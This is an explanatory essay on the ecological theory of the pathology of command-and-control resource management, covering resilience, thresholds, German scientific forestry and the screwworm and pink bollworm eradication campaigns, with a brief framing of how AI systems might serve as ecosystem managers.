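# The Pathology of Command-and-Control Natural Resource Management, and Whether AI Managers Would Escape It

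## What command-and-control management is, and what resilience means

Command-and-control management means holding an ecosystem near a target by suppressing its natural variation from the top down. For example, a forest agency that wants standing timber puts out every small fire early because small fires kill some of the trees. This works for years, but the dead wood and undergrowth that those fires would have burned pile up on the forest floor. When a fire then starts on a hot, windy day and crews cannot reach it in time, it has far more to burn than the fires they put out.

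In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that stories like this one follow a general pattern, which they called a pathology: control succeeds, the ecosystem loses its capacity to absorb shocks, and managers respond to the resulting crisis with more control. Critics doubt that the pattern is general, and some blame clumsy control rather than control itself. The dispute matters more now that AI systems could take over part of the manager's work. An AI that forecasts better and reacts faster might avoid people's mistakes, but it might also suppress variation so well that the eventual failure is larger. The two questions are whether the pathology describes what happens when people control ecosystems, and whether a more capable AI manager would escape it or intensify it.

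### Two meanings of "command and control"

Economists use "command and control" to mean a type of policy instrument: regulation that dictates what polluters must do, as opposed to a tax or tradable permit that makes pollution expensive. Holling and Meffe's sense concerns what management does to the ecosystem, so a policy can fit one sense and not the other. A government that pays a bounty for every wolf shot is using an incentive, but it is practising command-and-control management in Holling and Meffe's sense because it is trying to hold one population down. A law that requires landowners to burn part of their land every year fits only the economists' sense, because it restores variation to the ecosystem.

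Holling and Meffe did not fully separate the senses. In their abstract, they equate "command and control" with "regulations" and propose incentives as part of the solution. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, separated the senses more clearly while trying to turn the idea into a theory with separately testable parts. He noted that mandates about technology, which economists would classify as command and control, are common in communities that manage their own resources without much central direction.

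Cox himself, though, uses the phrase to mean a "problematically large" degree of centralisation and control. This makes harm part of the definition, so the claim that command and control does harm can hardly turn out false. The neutral definition (suppressing variation to hold a target) allows that claim to be tested and doesn't specify who does the suppressing. Cox traced the theory's emphasis on a powerful central authority to work by James Scott and James Acheson. He credited Holling and Meffe mostly with the ecological chain, in which managers simplify their picture of a system, impose that picture on it, suppress functions the picture leaves out, and so make the system more vulnerable.

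According to Holling and Meffe, command and control assumes a problem with clear boundaries, few moving parts and effects roughly in proportion to their causes. Some systems fit this description. In *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997) described the simplest mathematical version, a system that returns to the same balance point however far anyone pushes it, and remarked that such a system cannot surprise its manager. They worried that people assume this behaviour, often without noticing, when they make large changes to nature.

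### Resilience and stability

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, proposed separate terms for two properties that ecologists had treated as one. He defined stability as the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the amount of disturbance a system can absorb and still keep its basic structure and ways of functioning. A system can be very resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

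Holling reported that the annual catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. Those four decades of good catches gave no obvious sign that the population was vulnerable. The catch then rose noticeably for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction in the lake. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, but lampreys were still scarce when the collapse came. Holling adopted the explanation that fishing was already taking about as much as the population could bear, so even a small extra loss was too much. Fishing also shifts a population towards younger fish, which can bring it to a point where a slight rise in deaths sets off a collapse.

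A tent caterpillar population on Vancouver Island shows the reverse, with low stability and high resilience. The patches where the caterpillars can live grow and shrink with the weather. In good years, vigorous caterpillars colonise new patches, but more sluggish ones later outnumber them and the local population dies out. Numbers swing widely from year to year, but some patches remain habitable even in the worst years, and the population as a whole persists.

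Holling claimed that if the lamprey had not wiped out the trout, something else would have. One lake cannot establish that, since the new predator alone may explain the collapse. He acknowledged that catch records also exaggerate sudden drops. His stronger evidence comes from fisheries that failed earlier. The lake herring of Lake Erie crashed in the early 1920s, before the water deteriorated most, and did not recover when fishing eased, as they should have if fishing had only thinned the stock. He also admitted that his sample was biased, since few cases had long records and some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

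Holling thought that a system can be resilient without being stable, and even that fluctuation can produce resilience. His leading example was the spruce budworm, a caterpillar whose outbreaks kill mature fir and make room for new forest. He also cited thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects, in which populations in extreme climates fluctuated more than those in mild climates and coped better with extremes. This is suggestive, but the populations had different evolutionary histories. The case against command and control requires evidence that reducing a population's fluctuations for a few decades would make it fragile, and the survey data don't show that.

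Some ecologists, following Stuart Pimm, use "resilience" for the speed of return to equilibrium, which is close to what Holling called stability. Ludwig and colleagues warned that the two meanings could be confused. An agency could report that its forest is resilient because it recovers quickly from small disturbances, and this would be true in Pimm's sense even if the forest were becoming less able to survive a large one. Holling's own definition also broadened over time. In *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, Holling and Sundstrom (2015) added the ability to reorganise and to learn from disturbance. Gunderson (2000), in *Ecological Resilience*, also used the narrower definition, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb, which is easier to test.

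Resilience is still hard to measure. The obvious way to find out how large a shock a forest can take is to subject it to one. Holling sketched measures based on a system's distance from the edge of its safe range, but conceded that they would require an immense amount of knowledge that ecologists would seldom have.

Resilience is not always good. A lake full of algae can be very resilient, which makes it hard to clean up. Anyone who uses the word has to say which condition should persist, against what kind of disturbance, and for how long.

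### Slow variables, thresholds and the way back

Ludwig and colleagues used a raft to explain the remaining ideas. When people move about on it, it tilts and then rights itself. If someone keeps adding cargo on top, the raft still floats level, so nothing seems to have changed, but a smaller movement by the passengers will tip it over. Eventually the load is so heavy that the raft capsizes whatever they do.

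Ecologists call a quantity a slow variable if it changes gradually and sets how a system responds to fast events. In a forest, fuel on the ground and the age of the trees are slow variables that change over decades, while fires and insect numbers are fast. Holling and Sundstrom say that slow variables determine a system's resilience. A manager who watches only the acres burned each year is ignoring the slow variables.

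The raft has a threshold, a tilt beyond which it capsizes instead of righting itself. Once capsized, it can stay upside down. Alternative stable states are two or more conditions in which the same ecosystem can persist under the same outside circumstances. They are "stable" only in a loose sense, since they fluctuate all the time. Removing the cargo from a capsized raft does not turn it upright, and for a similar reason, reversing the change that made an ecosystem collapse may not restore it.

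Shallow lakes are the best-studied real case. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, described what happens when fertiliser and sewage add nutrients to a clear lake with plants growing on its bed. At first the water hardly changes, because the plants keep it clear by taking up nutrients, holding the mud in place and sheltering the tiny grazing animals that eat algae. Past some nutrient level, the water becomes too murky for the plants, and when they die back, all three effects stop together. Fish then eat the unprotected grazers and stir up the mud as they feed, which keeps the water murky.

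Suppose the local authority now cuts the nutrients back to the level just before the collapse. The lake stays turbid because the plants that used to clear it are gone. It recovers only at a substantially lower nutrient level. Scientists call this difference between the paths to collapse and recovery hysteresis. The Dutch lake Veluwe followed this pattern as its phosphorus rose and later fell. Sometimes a direct change to the lake can push it back over the threshold without waiting for outside conditions to change. In whole-lake experiments, removing most of the fish for a time returned lakes to a lasting clear state, provided nutrients were not too high.

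A lake can also leave the clear state by either route. Nutrients can build up gradually until the clear state no longer exists, or a storm or disease can knock the lake out of a clear state that has become precarious. In both cases, resilience shrinks before any visible change. Scheffer and colleagues judged early warnings hard to obtain. Ludwig and colleagues were slightly more hopeful. They suggested that a system near a threshold may take longer and longer to recover from disturbances, but cautioned that the link between recovery time and resilience is not straightforward.

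Crossing a threshold may not look dramatic at the time. On grazing land, fire kills shrubs but needs grass to spread. Walker and Meyers (2004) described a density of shrubs beyond which too little grass remains to carry a fire that would burn them. Past that density, the land is on its way to becoming thicket, but the vegetation can change so slowly that nobody notices. Fire prevention, a form of command and control, is one of the things that helped trees and shrubs spread across dry grasslands in the western United States. In a 17-year experiment that Holling cited, stopping the grazing did not bring the grass back once the trees were large and dense, and the trees had to be removed.

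Outside the textbook cases, shifts between alternative stable states are less common than the popularity of the idea might suggest, or at least less well documented. Capon (2015) reported on a review of 135 freshwater papers chosen because they used the language of sudden change, which tilted the sample towards finding such shifts. The reviewers still found little empirical evidence of them, except in some shallow temperate lakes. Even the evidence from those lakes is now disputed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) concluded that neither bimodality (values clustering around two levels) nor alternative equilibria help explain long-term patterns in chlorophyll, the pigment researchers measure to estimate how much algae the water holds.

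Holling had met this objection before. In his memoir *A Journey of Discovery* (2006), he recalled that the ecologists Sousa and Connell searched published population records in 1985 and found no sign of multiple states. He replied that their records were too short, because a fair test on a forest insect has to cover several generations of trees, perhaps 150 years, and they had 45. The reply is reasonable, but it also implies that 45 years of data can do little to confirm the idea.

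Doubt about alternative states weakens the case for the pathology but does not defeat it. A forest might accumulate fuel under fire suppression, burn severely, and then regrow as the same kind of forest. That would be a serious harm from control, and it requires only a slow variable that nobody was managing. The stronger claim, that control can tip an ecosystem into a different state from which it will not return by itself, needs evidence of a threshold in that particular ecosystem.

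### What an AI manager is

An AI manager is an AI system that chooses, and perhaps carries out, interventions in an ecosystem, while people set its goals and limits. The term covers a range of roles. In the forest agency, the smallest role is to forecast where fires are likely to start tomorrow, while a duty officer does everything else. In a larger role, the system recommends which fires to fight and which to leave burning, and the officer can overrule it. In a still larger role, it sends out crews and aircraft unless the officer objects in time. In the largest role, it runs the whole season by itself, burning some stands on purpose and protecting others, and people step in only to revise its goals and limits.

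A forecasting aid is barely a manager, since it chooses nothing, but it belongs in the range because of how people use forecasts. If the officer always sends crews wherever the map turns red, the program's forecast already largely determines where they go.

As of October 2026, AI plays a fairly modest role in ecosystem management. Agencies use machine learning to detect smoke in camera images, forecast river levels and identify animals in photographs, and people decide how to respond. Some gates, pumps and traps run automatically, but each does one narrow job. There is no well-known case of an agency handing an AI system the fire, pest or flood policy of an entire forest or river basin. Predictions about what such a system would do therefore rest on the theory of control and on the record of human managers.

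## The argument that suppressing variation leads to collapse

Holling and Meffe agreed that people benefit from controlling nature when they build safe houses, store food and use medicine to keep disease down. They thought trouble starts when managers try to control a complex and poorly understood ecosystem in the same way.

### The steps from success to crisis

*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gives an example from the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds there used to graze hard for a short time and then leave the land to recover. Some of the grasses have deep roots and survive both heavy grazing and drought. Others grow faster and attract more grazing animals, but they keep most of their bulk above ground and suffer badly in a drought. The fast growers spread while the herds were away, and the deep-rooted grasses took back land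 when the herds returned, so both kinds persisted.

Now suppose that ranchers take over the land. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Managers choose a target. The ranchers want a steady supply of beef, so they keep a moderate number of cattle on the land all the time.
2. Control succeeds. The fast-growing grasses spread, and the land becomes more productive.
3. The range of variation shrinks. Grazing no longer comes in bursts, so the deep-rooted grasses never regain the advantage and gradually disappear.
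4. Resilience falls, and nobody sees it. The deep-rooted grasses protected the soil and its ability to hold water, but in a wet year the cattle do just as well without them.
5. The agency in charge drops research and monitoring and concentrates on efficiency. A grazing office, say, keeps counting cattle but stops surveying the grass.
6. Industry and settlement come to depend on the control. Ranchers borrow money to expand, a slaughterhouse opens, and a town grows up around it.
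7. A shock brings a crisis. A drought that the old grassland would have survived kills the grass, and woody shrubs take over.
8. The answer is more control. The town cannot do without beef, so the office pays for feed, wells and shrub clearing, and the ranchers go back to keeping a constant herd.

The grazing office and the town are hypothetical, but the changes in the grass are the ones Holling described.

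The argument is strong because it holds even if everyone acts reasonably. It is reasonable to cut a survey that has found nothing wrong for twenty years, or to lend money to a ranch with a steady income. People make each of these decisions because the control has succeeded, so a long run of good years gives little reassurance. This also makes the argument hard to refute. Thirty good years might mean that the managers have solved the problem or that they have reached step 4. Someone would have to inspect the grass to find out which, because beef production alone can't show it.

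The grassland example also can't show on its own that steady grazing is to blame, because ranchers change the number of animals on the land as well as the timing of the grazing. Too many cattle could do harm even if they grazed in bursts. A test would compare ranches with the same average number of cattle, some grazed steadily and others in bursts, to see which came through a drought better.

### The ecological half and the institutional half

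The eight steps combine a claim about ecosystems with a claim about people. The first is that reducing natural variation makes an ecosystem less able to absorb shocks, which is central to Holling and Meffe's definition of the pathology. The second is that success makes agencies rigid and everyone else dependent on them. In what Holling and Meffe called the "ultimate pathology", agencies lose sight of their original purpose and become isolated from the ecosystem they manage, while society invests too much, demands more control and ignores the underlying changes.

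Steps 3 and 4, the shrinking variation and the falling resilience, are purely ecological. If they are right, a drought could ruin the grassland even if the grazing office had excellent scientists and no town depended on it. But such an office would probably notice the loss of the deep-rooted grasses, or at least learn from the drought, and it would be free to change course. These two steps can therefore explain a crisis, but not why people respond to it with more of the same management.

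That explanation comes from steps 5, 6 and 8, which are about people and could hold even if the ecosystem became no more fragile. If a town grows up because the beef supply is steady, a drought then does more damage because it harms the town too. The crisis in step 7 therefore needs only a shock and one of the halves, but the full pathology, in which each crisis leads to more control and then to another crisis, needs both halves.

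A manager that never stopped monitoring would escape step 5, but if people had told it only to keep beef production steady, it might record the loss of the deep-rooted grasses and do nothing to stop it.

In practice, the halves can be hard to separate, and the steps need not come in order. On the west coast of North America, hatcheries made salmon catches larger and more predictable. According to Holling, sport and commercial fishermen responded by investing more and fishing harder, which drove more and more of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction. The industry was left with a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to decline as ocean conditions changed. Here the investment came before the ecological loss and caused much of it. The wild stocks died out because of heavier fishing, not because their numbers had been steadied, and an agency that had also capped the catch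 might have kept both wild and hatchery salmon.

Holling's third main case from that year was insecticide spraying against the spruce budworm in eastern Canada. He and Meffe give farming, pulp mills, suburban development, fishing and hunting as examples of investment that grows up around control.

### The test from body temperature

Holling saw an awkward implication in his own argument. If reducing variation always reduces resilience, and agencies have no other way to manage, then people would have to stop managing nature and go back to being "children of nature". He thought this must be wrong, so he looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, not far below the temperature that would kill them, and use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals to do it. By Holling's argument they should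 be in trouble, but they have been extraordinarily successful.

Holling then collected figures on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. Cold-blooded animals on land, whose surroundings vary the most, could survive a range of about 40 degrees Celsius. The range was about 30 degrees for cold-blooded animals in water and about 20 degrees for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variation in a living system "inevitably" reduces resilience in whatever part is regulated.

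Three figures are too few to justify "inevitably". The groups differ in many other ways, and they evolved apart over millions of years, while an agency controls a forest for a few decades. The result also depends on whether one measures the resilience of one part of the animal or of the whole animal. Tight control of body temperature leaves a mammal less able than a lizard to tolerate changes in that temperature, but lets it stay active in a much wider range of weather.

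Holling explained why warm-blooded animals can do this safely. They regulate their temperature by five different mechanisms, from evaporating water to generating heat. None is especially efficient, but they work over different, overlapping ranges, so the failure of one is rarely fatal, and all of them respond continually to changes in the body. Holling thought that ecosystems often regulate themselves similarly. The many species of antelope on the East African savanna all shape the vegetation, but each feeds somewhat differently and responds differently to change, so the overall effect stays fairly consistent when one species does badly. Agencies, by contrast, had tended to settle on one efficient method and become isolated from what they were regulating.

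He added that warm-blooded animals, like high-performance aircraft, operate close to dangerous limits, and that doing so gives early signals when something changes. This model is riskier for a manager, because natural selection can continue with other animals when one misjudges the limit and dies, whereas a region usually has only one forest of its kind.

So Holling still held that control reduces resilience somewhere, but he rejected the claim that it has to end in collapse. This considerable concession shifts much of the blame from control itself to how agencies carry it out.

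### The golden rule

Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that natural resource managers should try to retain "critical types and ranges of natural variation" so that the system stays resilient. On the African grassland, a rancher who followed the rule would graze the land hard and then rest it, instead of keeping the same herd on it all year.

The rule doesn't specify which types of variation are critical. A forest varies in how often it burns, how many insects it holds, how old its trees are and much else, and harvesting timber always changes some of these. Presumably a type of variation is critical if losing it would make the forest less resilient. But then the rule amounts to keeping whatever variation the forest needs, which is true but not very helpful. The rancher can apply it only because Holling explained how the grasses compete. The rule offers much less guidance where nobody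 knows the mechanism, and poorly understood ecosystems are the ones that worried Holling and Meffe.

How wide a range to keep is just as unclear. The natural range of forest fires includes rare ones that burn everything for miles, which no agency would allow near a town if it could prevent them. Managers could try to restore the ecosystem's past variation, but they would have to choose which period to copy, because people set fire to many landscapes for thousands of years before any agency existed, and the climate has changed since. Cox compared the rule to Aristotle's golden mean, the desirable middle ground between two extremes, but the golden mean leaves much the same question open.

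The golden rule can still be used to set the burden of proof. Managers often assume that steadier is better unless someone shows otherwise. Under the rule, an agency that wanted to hold something constant would first have to give some reason to think the ecosystem can do without the variation.

### Cox's four paths

A vague theory can do harm if it becomes popular. Cox cited the "tragedy of the commons", Garrett Hardin's argument that people who share a resource will ruin it. Some readers took Hardin to mean that shared ownership always fails, and many used his argument to justify central government control. Others replied that he had really described resources with no ownership arrangements. Cox thought the pathology of command and control could cause the same sort of confusion.

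To make it more precise, Cox combined Holling and Meffe's paper with *Seeing Like a State* (2020), a book by the political scientist James Scott first published in 1998, and a 2006 article by the anthropologist James Acheson on why institutions fail to manage resources well. He broke the three works' claims into elements, most of which are either present or absent in a given case, and arranged them into four causal paths.

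The enabling path covers the conditions that make heavy-handed control likely. A central authority has power over a large area, and the people who live there have little power to resist. Professionals recommend the remedies that their training and careers favour. Decision makers believe that comprehensive planning will bring progress, an outlook that Scott called high modernism. A large timber company can have all of these features, so the authority need not be a government. These conditions produce a "technical fix", a remedy based on a simplified picture of the system.

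In the panacea path, the authority applies the same fix everywhere, and it fails where it does not fit. Cox mentioned the rice terraces of Bali, where specialists introduced Green Revolution farming methods that worked badly with the farmers' pest control system and the local soil. The harm comes from adding something that clashes with what is already there.

The suppression path is Holling and Meffe's ecological chain, in which managers who concentrate on one product cause harm by removing functions they didn't consider. Cox found two versions of what happens next. In Holling and Meffe's version, the system becomes vulnerable and a disturbance makes it collapse. In Scott's, the system depended on the missing functions, so it deteriorates even without a disturbance.

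Lock-in is the last path. Managers respond to the damage by treating its symptoms, often with another technical fix, and leave the cause alone.

SESMAD is a research database on how people govern shared environments. Its entry *Failure of centralized control* lists what we should find if a closely related theory is right, including highly centralised authority, very few measures of success, no local autonomy and a deteriorating resource. The table below combines some of these with observations that follow from Cox's descriptions.

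| Path | Who described it | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Scott and Acheson, except for the complexity of the ecosystem, which comes from Holling and Meffe | A few people decide for a large area, and local users have little say |
| Panacea | Scott and Acheson | The same rules apply everywhere, and results are worst where local conditions are most unusual |
| Suppression | All three works, with the loss of resilience from Holling and Meffe and Scott | Managers track one or two products, diversity falls, and shocks of the same size do more damage over time |
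| Lock-in | Mainly Holling and Meffe, with examples in Scott | Managers spend more and more on control while the ecosystem gets worse |

A manager can fail by one path while avoiding the others. A company might know its own land well and avoid every mistake on the panacea path, but still suppress variation that the forest needs. The table's most useful prediction for testing whether suppressing variation leads to collapse is that shocks of the same size do more damage over time. Researchers could test this without first measuring resilience, though they would have to allow for the growth of towns and industry, which raises the damage by itself.

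Cox also noted a standard objection to the suppression path, which is that managing for a single goal sometimes protects everything the goal depends on. The US Endangered Species Act relies partly on this idea, since an agency that has to save one species may have to save its whole habitat. Conservationists have long argued about how well this works, but it shows that a narrow target does not always lead managers to neglect the rest of the system. The outcome depends largely on whether the target needs the rest of the ecosystem and how soon it would suffer without it.

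The evidence for the theory as a whole is weaker than its popularity suggests. Of the seven works SESMAD links to its entry on the theory, two describe it, five support it and none contradict it. Scott's book is one of the five, and its subtitle shows that he set out to explain schemes that had failed. A set of failed cases can show how central control goes wrong, but not how often it does.

### Scientific forestry in Germany

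Scott's main example from nature is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were worried about a growing shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, the state's forests could yield each year. As Scott tells it, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a precise count. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the nail for its size. They then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would hold, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

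The tables recorded only commercial timber. That alone did no harm, since any table has to leave out most things. But foresters then began to remake the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. They favoured the Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and has valuable wood. At first they saw it as a way to revive overused mixed forests, but the first crop was so profitable that hardly anyone tried to bring the mixed forests back.

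For one generation of trees, which could take eighty years to mature, the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply and produced more uniform timber in less time, as the foresters wanted. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forests had provided, but these losses did not appear in the revenue tables. Foresters in much of the world copied the German method.

The problems became obvious only after the second generation of conifers had been planted, about a century after the start. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30 percent of their production over two or three generations. He argues that the first spruces had drawn on fertility that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil over a long time. Foresters had cleared away the litter and dead wood that would have helped to replenish it, which also removed much of the habitat of the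 insects, birds and mammals that help build soil. Trees of one age and species were also more likely to come down together in a storm, and they were an ideal place for pests that specialise in spruce to multiply.

Only the damage from storms and pests closely fits Holling and Meffe's account, because in those cases the forest had become worse at absorbing shocks. The foresters were also depleting the soil, a slow variable they did not measure, but that would have reduced yields even with perfect weather and no pests.

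The foresters noticed what was missing and tried to restore it through what they called "forest hygiene". They hung up nesting boxes for the birds that used to live in hollow trees. They raised ant colonies and moved them into the forest, where local schoolchildren looked after the nests, and they reintroduced several species of spider. But they kept planting a single species of conifer, so they were providing by hand what the mixed forest had once provided without their help. Scott adds that forests like these need more and more outside intervention, including fertiliser and insecticide, to keep going.

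The case is limited evidence for the pathology. Scott calls it a parable and uses it as a metaphor for how states see the world. A loss of 20 to 30 percent is serious, but it is not a collapse, and the first crop was unusually good. By itself, the figure doesn't show that the spruce forests ended up producing less timber than the overused mixed forests they replaced. The case does show fairly well how long success can last before the damage appears. A forester who planted the first spruces could have watched them closely for his entire career and found nothing wrong with the wood, because he would have had to study the soil to detect the problem.

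### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when investment, habit and dependence make a failing form of management hard to abandon. Cox treated it as an example of path dependence, the tendency for each step in one direction to make another more likely because switching keeps getting harder. Suppose an agency protects a forest and a pulp mill opens nearby. If the agency changes its policy, one mill may close. Once there are ten mills, the same change could wreck the regional economy, so the policy is much harder to give up even if it works no better than it did at the start.

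Holling and Meffe described how dependence on control leads people to deny that anything is wrong, and then to demand subsidies and more control. They thought environmentalists could also make matters worse by asking only for tighter regulation and more prohibitions. This criticism conflates the two senses of "command and control". A limit on salmon fishing, for example, restricts fishermen without suppressing the natural variation of the fish.

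It can also be hard to tell whether a remedy treats a symptom or a cause. Cox pointed out that cleaning up pollution looks like a solution if the problem is the pollution, but like a way to avoid one if the problem is the industry that produces it. He acknowledged that treating symptoms can sometimes lead to deeper changes, and that this may be the most realistic approach where lock-in is strong. He also doubted that decentralisation would solve the problem, since local communities and private companies get locked in too.

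By the 1980s, Holling had come to think that the growing pathology was a passing phase that a sudden burst of learning could end. In New Brunswick, for example, an impending timber shortage led to a new forest law. But if a crisis can lead either to more control or to reform, neither outcome counts against the theory unless someone says in advance which to expect. Holling's partial answer was that the better kind of management was possible only where the ecosystem was still resilient and the public still trusted the people in charge. Researchers could test this by checking whether agencies that reformed after a crisis had kept more resilience and trust than agencies that did not reform.

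## The objection that the fault lies in poor control, not in control

Holling accepted that an animal can thrive while holding its temperature steady all its life. Critics of the pathology thesis think a competent agency can often keep an ecosystem steady with similar success, so the well-known disasters show only that some agencies did the job badly. They can point to Dutch flood defences or the early treatment of budworm hot spots in Canada, but their best example is the campaign against the screwworm, a flesh-eating fly.

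This objection can become as hard to refute as the theory it disputes. If critics count any control that fails as poor control, good control can never fail, by definition. They need to define good control in advance, and then find managers who practised it for a long time without a crisis.

### How sterile flies eradicated the screwworm

The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae feed on the living flesh, which can kill an untreated cow. According to the 2026 review *Of cattle and humans*, the fly once ranged from the southern United States to central Argentina.

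The campaign relied on the fact that a female screwworm mates only once. Factories reared huge numbers of flies and sterilised them with radiation, and aircraft dropped them over infested land. A wild female that mated with a sterile male laid eggs that never hatched. If there are nine sterile males for every wild one, and they compete equally well for mates, nine tenths of the wild females leave no offspring. If that makes the next generation a fifth the size of the last, releasing the same number of sterile males again gives 45 for every wild one. The method therefore becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer, which the review *Sex or poison?* counts among the method's main attractions.

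Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, date the start of the campaign to 1957 in Florida and 1962 in Texas. Eradication from the United States is usually dated to 1966, but flies kept coming back from Mexico, with outbreaks in 1968, 1972 and later in the 1970s. The Southwest had its last locally acquired case in 1982. By then the campaign was moving south to put more distance between the fly and the U.S. border. According to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, Mexico was free of the fly in 1991, Guatemala and Belize in 1994, El Salvador in 1995 and Honduras in 1996, and Nicaragua had its last case in 1997. At the peak, Honduras and Nicaragua each received about 120 million sterile flies a week. The campaign ended in Panama, where a permanent barrier of sterile flies across a narrow strip of land kept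 out flies from South America. Eradication cost more than 750 million dollars.

Some of the success was due to the weather. In late 1971, storms brought heavy rain to the Gulf Coast, and the fly population grew even though aircraft were releasing about 135 million sterile flies a week. A large outbreak followed in 1972. Gutierrez and colleagues found that cold and rainfall helped predict the next year's number of cases in the Southwest, while the number of sterile flies released did not. The sterile flies may still have helped. The agency used ranchers' reports to decide where to send them, so worse outbreaks got more flies, which could hide their effect. In tropical countries, which had no cold winters to help, Gutierrez and colleagues credit the sterile flies, although they put the average efficacy of the releases at only about 1.7 percent.

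### The return of the screwworm

The barrier held for about two decades. Panama's cases then rose from around 25 a year to more than 6,000 in 2023, according to EcoAmericas. The country declared an emergency that July, and the fly spread through Central America and reached Mexico in late 2024. In September 2025, inspectors found it less than 70 miles from the Texas border (Texas Public Radio, *Mexico reports its northernmost detection of New World screwworm*, 2025). The infested animal was a young cow that had apparently come to a certified feedlot from southern Mexico, where the fly was already present.

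The first American case of the outbreak was a calf in South Texas in June 2026. For a while the response seemed to be working. KEDT's *New World screwworm cases climb to 50* (2026) reported 50 cases by 21 September. The US Department of Agriculture had released more than a billion sterile flies in Texas since February, and Texas had begun to lift restrictions on moving animals. But the entomologist Sonja Swiger told Marfa Public Radio that the summer had been too hot and dry for the fly. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) counted 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November, 104 of them that month.

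The next day, Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reported that the screwworm fly was approaching California and that the sterile flies used to stop it were in short supply. Two plants, in Panama and Mexico, were producing about 200 million sterile flies a week. Officials shifted some releases from Texas towards Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases then appeared in South Texas. A new plant in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027, but production will take time to build up.

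People disagree about why the barrier failed. Kurt Duchez of the Wildlife Conservation Society told EcoAmericas that migrants and smugglers crossing the Darién jungle, and the animals with them, probably carried the fly through. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization lists increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance and response. Some entomologists suspect that the strain of sterile fly became less effective, perhaps over decades.

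The eradication was still a success by any ordinary measure. The Southwest went more than forty years without a locally acquired case, and the present outbreak is so far small by past standards. The figures that Gutierrez and colleagues used imply about 2,700 reported cases in the Southwest in a typical year of the original campaign.

The fly's return looks mostly like lapsed maintenance. The barrier needed constant upkeep because the fly remained common in South America and would spread north whenever the barrier weakened. The barrier also had little backup. A fact sheet from APHIS, the animal and plant health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, describes the Panama plant as the only one of its kind in North America. One plant might supply a narrow strip of land, but once the fly was loose in Central America, the plant had far more ground to cover. Honduras alone had once needed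 more than half of what the two plants make today.

Screwworm eradication would be a case of the full pathology only if the fly's absence made the land less able to cope with its return, and there is little sign of that. Dead wood builds up in a forest that is never allowed to burn, but nothing similar builds up on a ranch without screwworms. More cattle are at risk, since the Texas herd grew from 6.53 million in 1974 to 12.32 million in 2016, and Gutierrez and colleagues think eradication explains part of that growth. But this is a growing dependence on eradication, which belongs to the institutional half of the theory.

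The institutional half fits much better. The industry grew up around the control, surveillance had gaps, and the region came to rely on one efficient method, whereas warm-blooded animals use five overlapping methods to regulate their temperature. If the strain did fail, decades of quiet also hid a slow deterioration, as Holling and Meffe would have expected, though in the manager's tool rather than the ecosystem. The response has been more of the same control, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because sterile flies have beaten this pest before.

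### The pink bollworm

The critics' other good case is the pink bollworm, a moth native to Asia whose caterpillars chew through cotton bolls to eat the seeds. It had reached the United States by 1917. According to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, releases of sterile moths, which began in 1968, kept it from establishing itself in California's San Joaquin Valley for more than twenty years. The moth still cost the American cotton industry about 32 million dollars a year in lost yield and control costs. In 2002, growers began a campaign that eradicated it from the country's cotton fields and from neighbouring parts of Mexico.

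Bt cotton, which carries bacterial genes for toxins that kill the caterpillars, destroyed much of the population. The danger was that the few resistant insects left alive would breed with each other and spread their resistance. Regulations therefore required growers to plant refuges of ordinary cotton, where susceptible caterpillars could survive. A resistant moth from a Bt field would then probably mate with a susceptible moth from a refuge, and most of their offspring would still be vulnerable to the toxin.

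Between 1996 and 2005, most growers in Arizona complied with the refuge requirement, and ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's crop every year. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* credits the refuges, together with some biological disadvantages of resistance, with keeping the moths susceptible until they were eradicated. In China, resistance rose slightly and then fell back. The moth became resistant to two Bt toxins in India and to one in Pakistan.

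The critics can fairly say that the same tool worked or failed depending on how people used it. But Holling and Meffe's defenders can also cite this case. Arizona growers succeeded partly because they left some of the pest alive in refuges for years, which is very close to the golden rule. The refuges kept resistance, the slow variable, from building up.

Defenders of the theory might add that a cotton field is simpler than the ecosystems Holling and Meffe worried about, and that removing an invasive moth takes away no variation that the native ecosystem relied on. Both points are reasonable. But if defenders classify a system as simple only after control has worked there, no success could count as evidence against the theory.

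### Cases chosen because they failed

Holling and Meffe wrote that command and control "usually" has unforeseen consequences. A collection of disasters can't support that claim, because it doesn't show how often such consequences occur. The claim is also much weaker than the claim that there is a pathology, since almost any large programme has some consequence that nobody foresaw.

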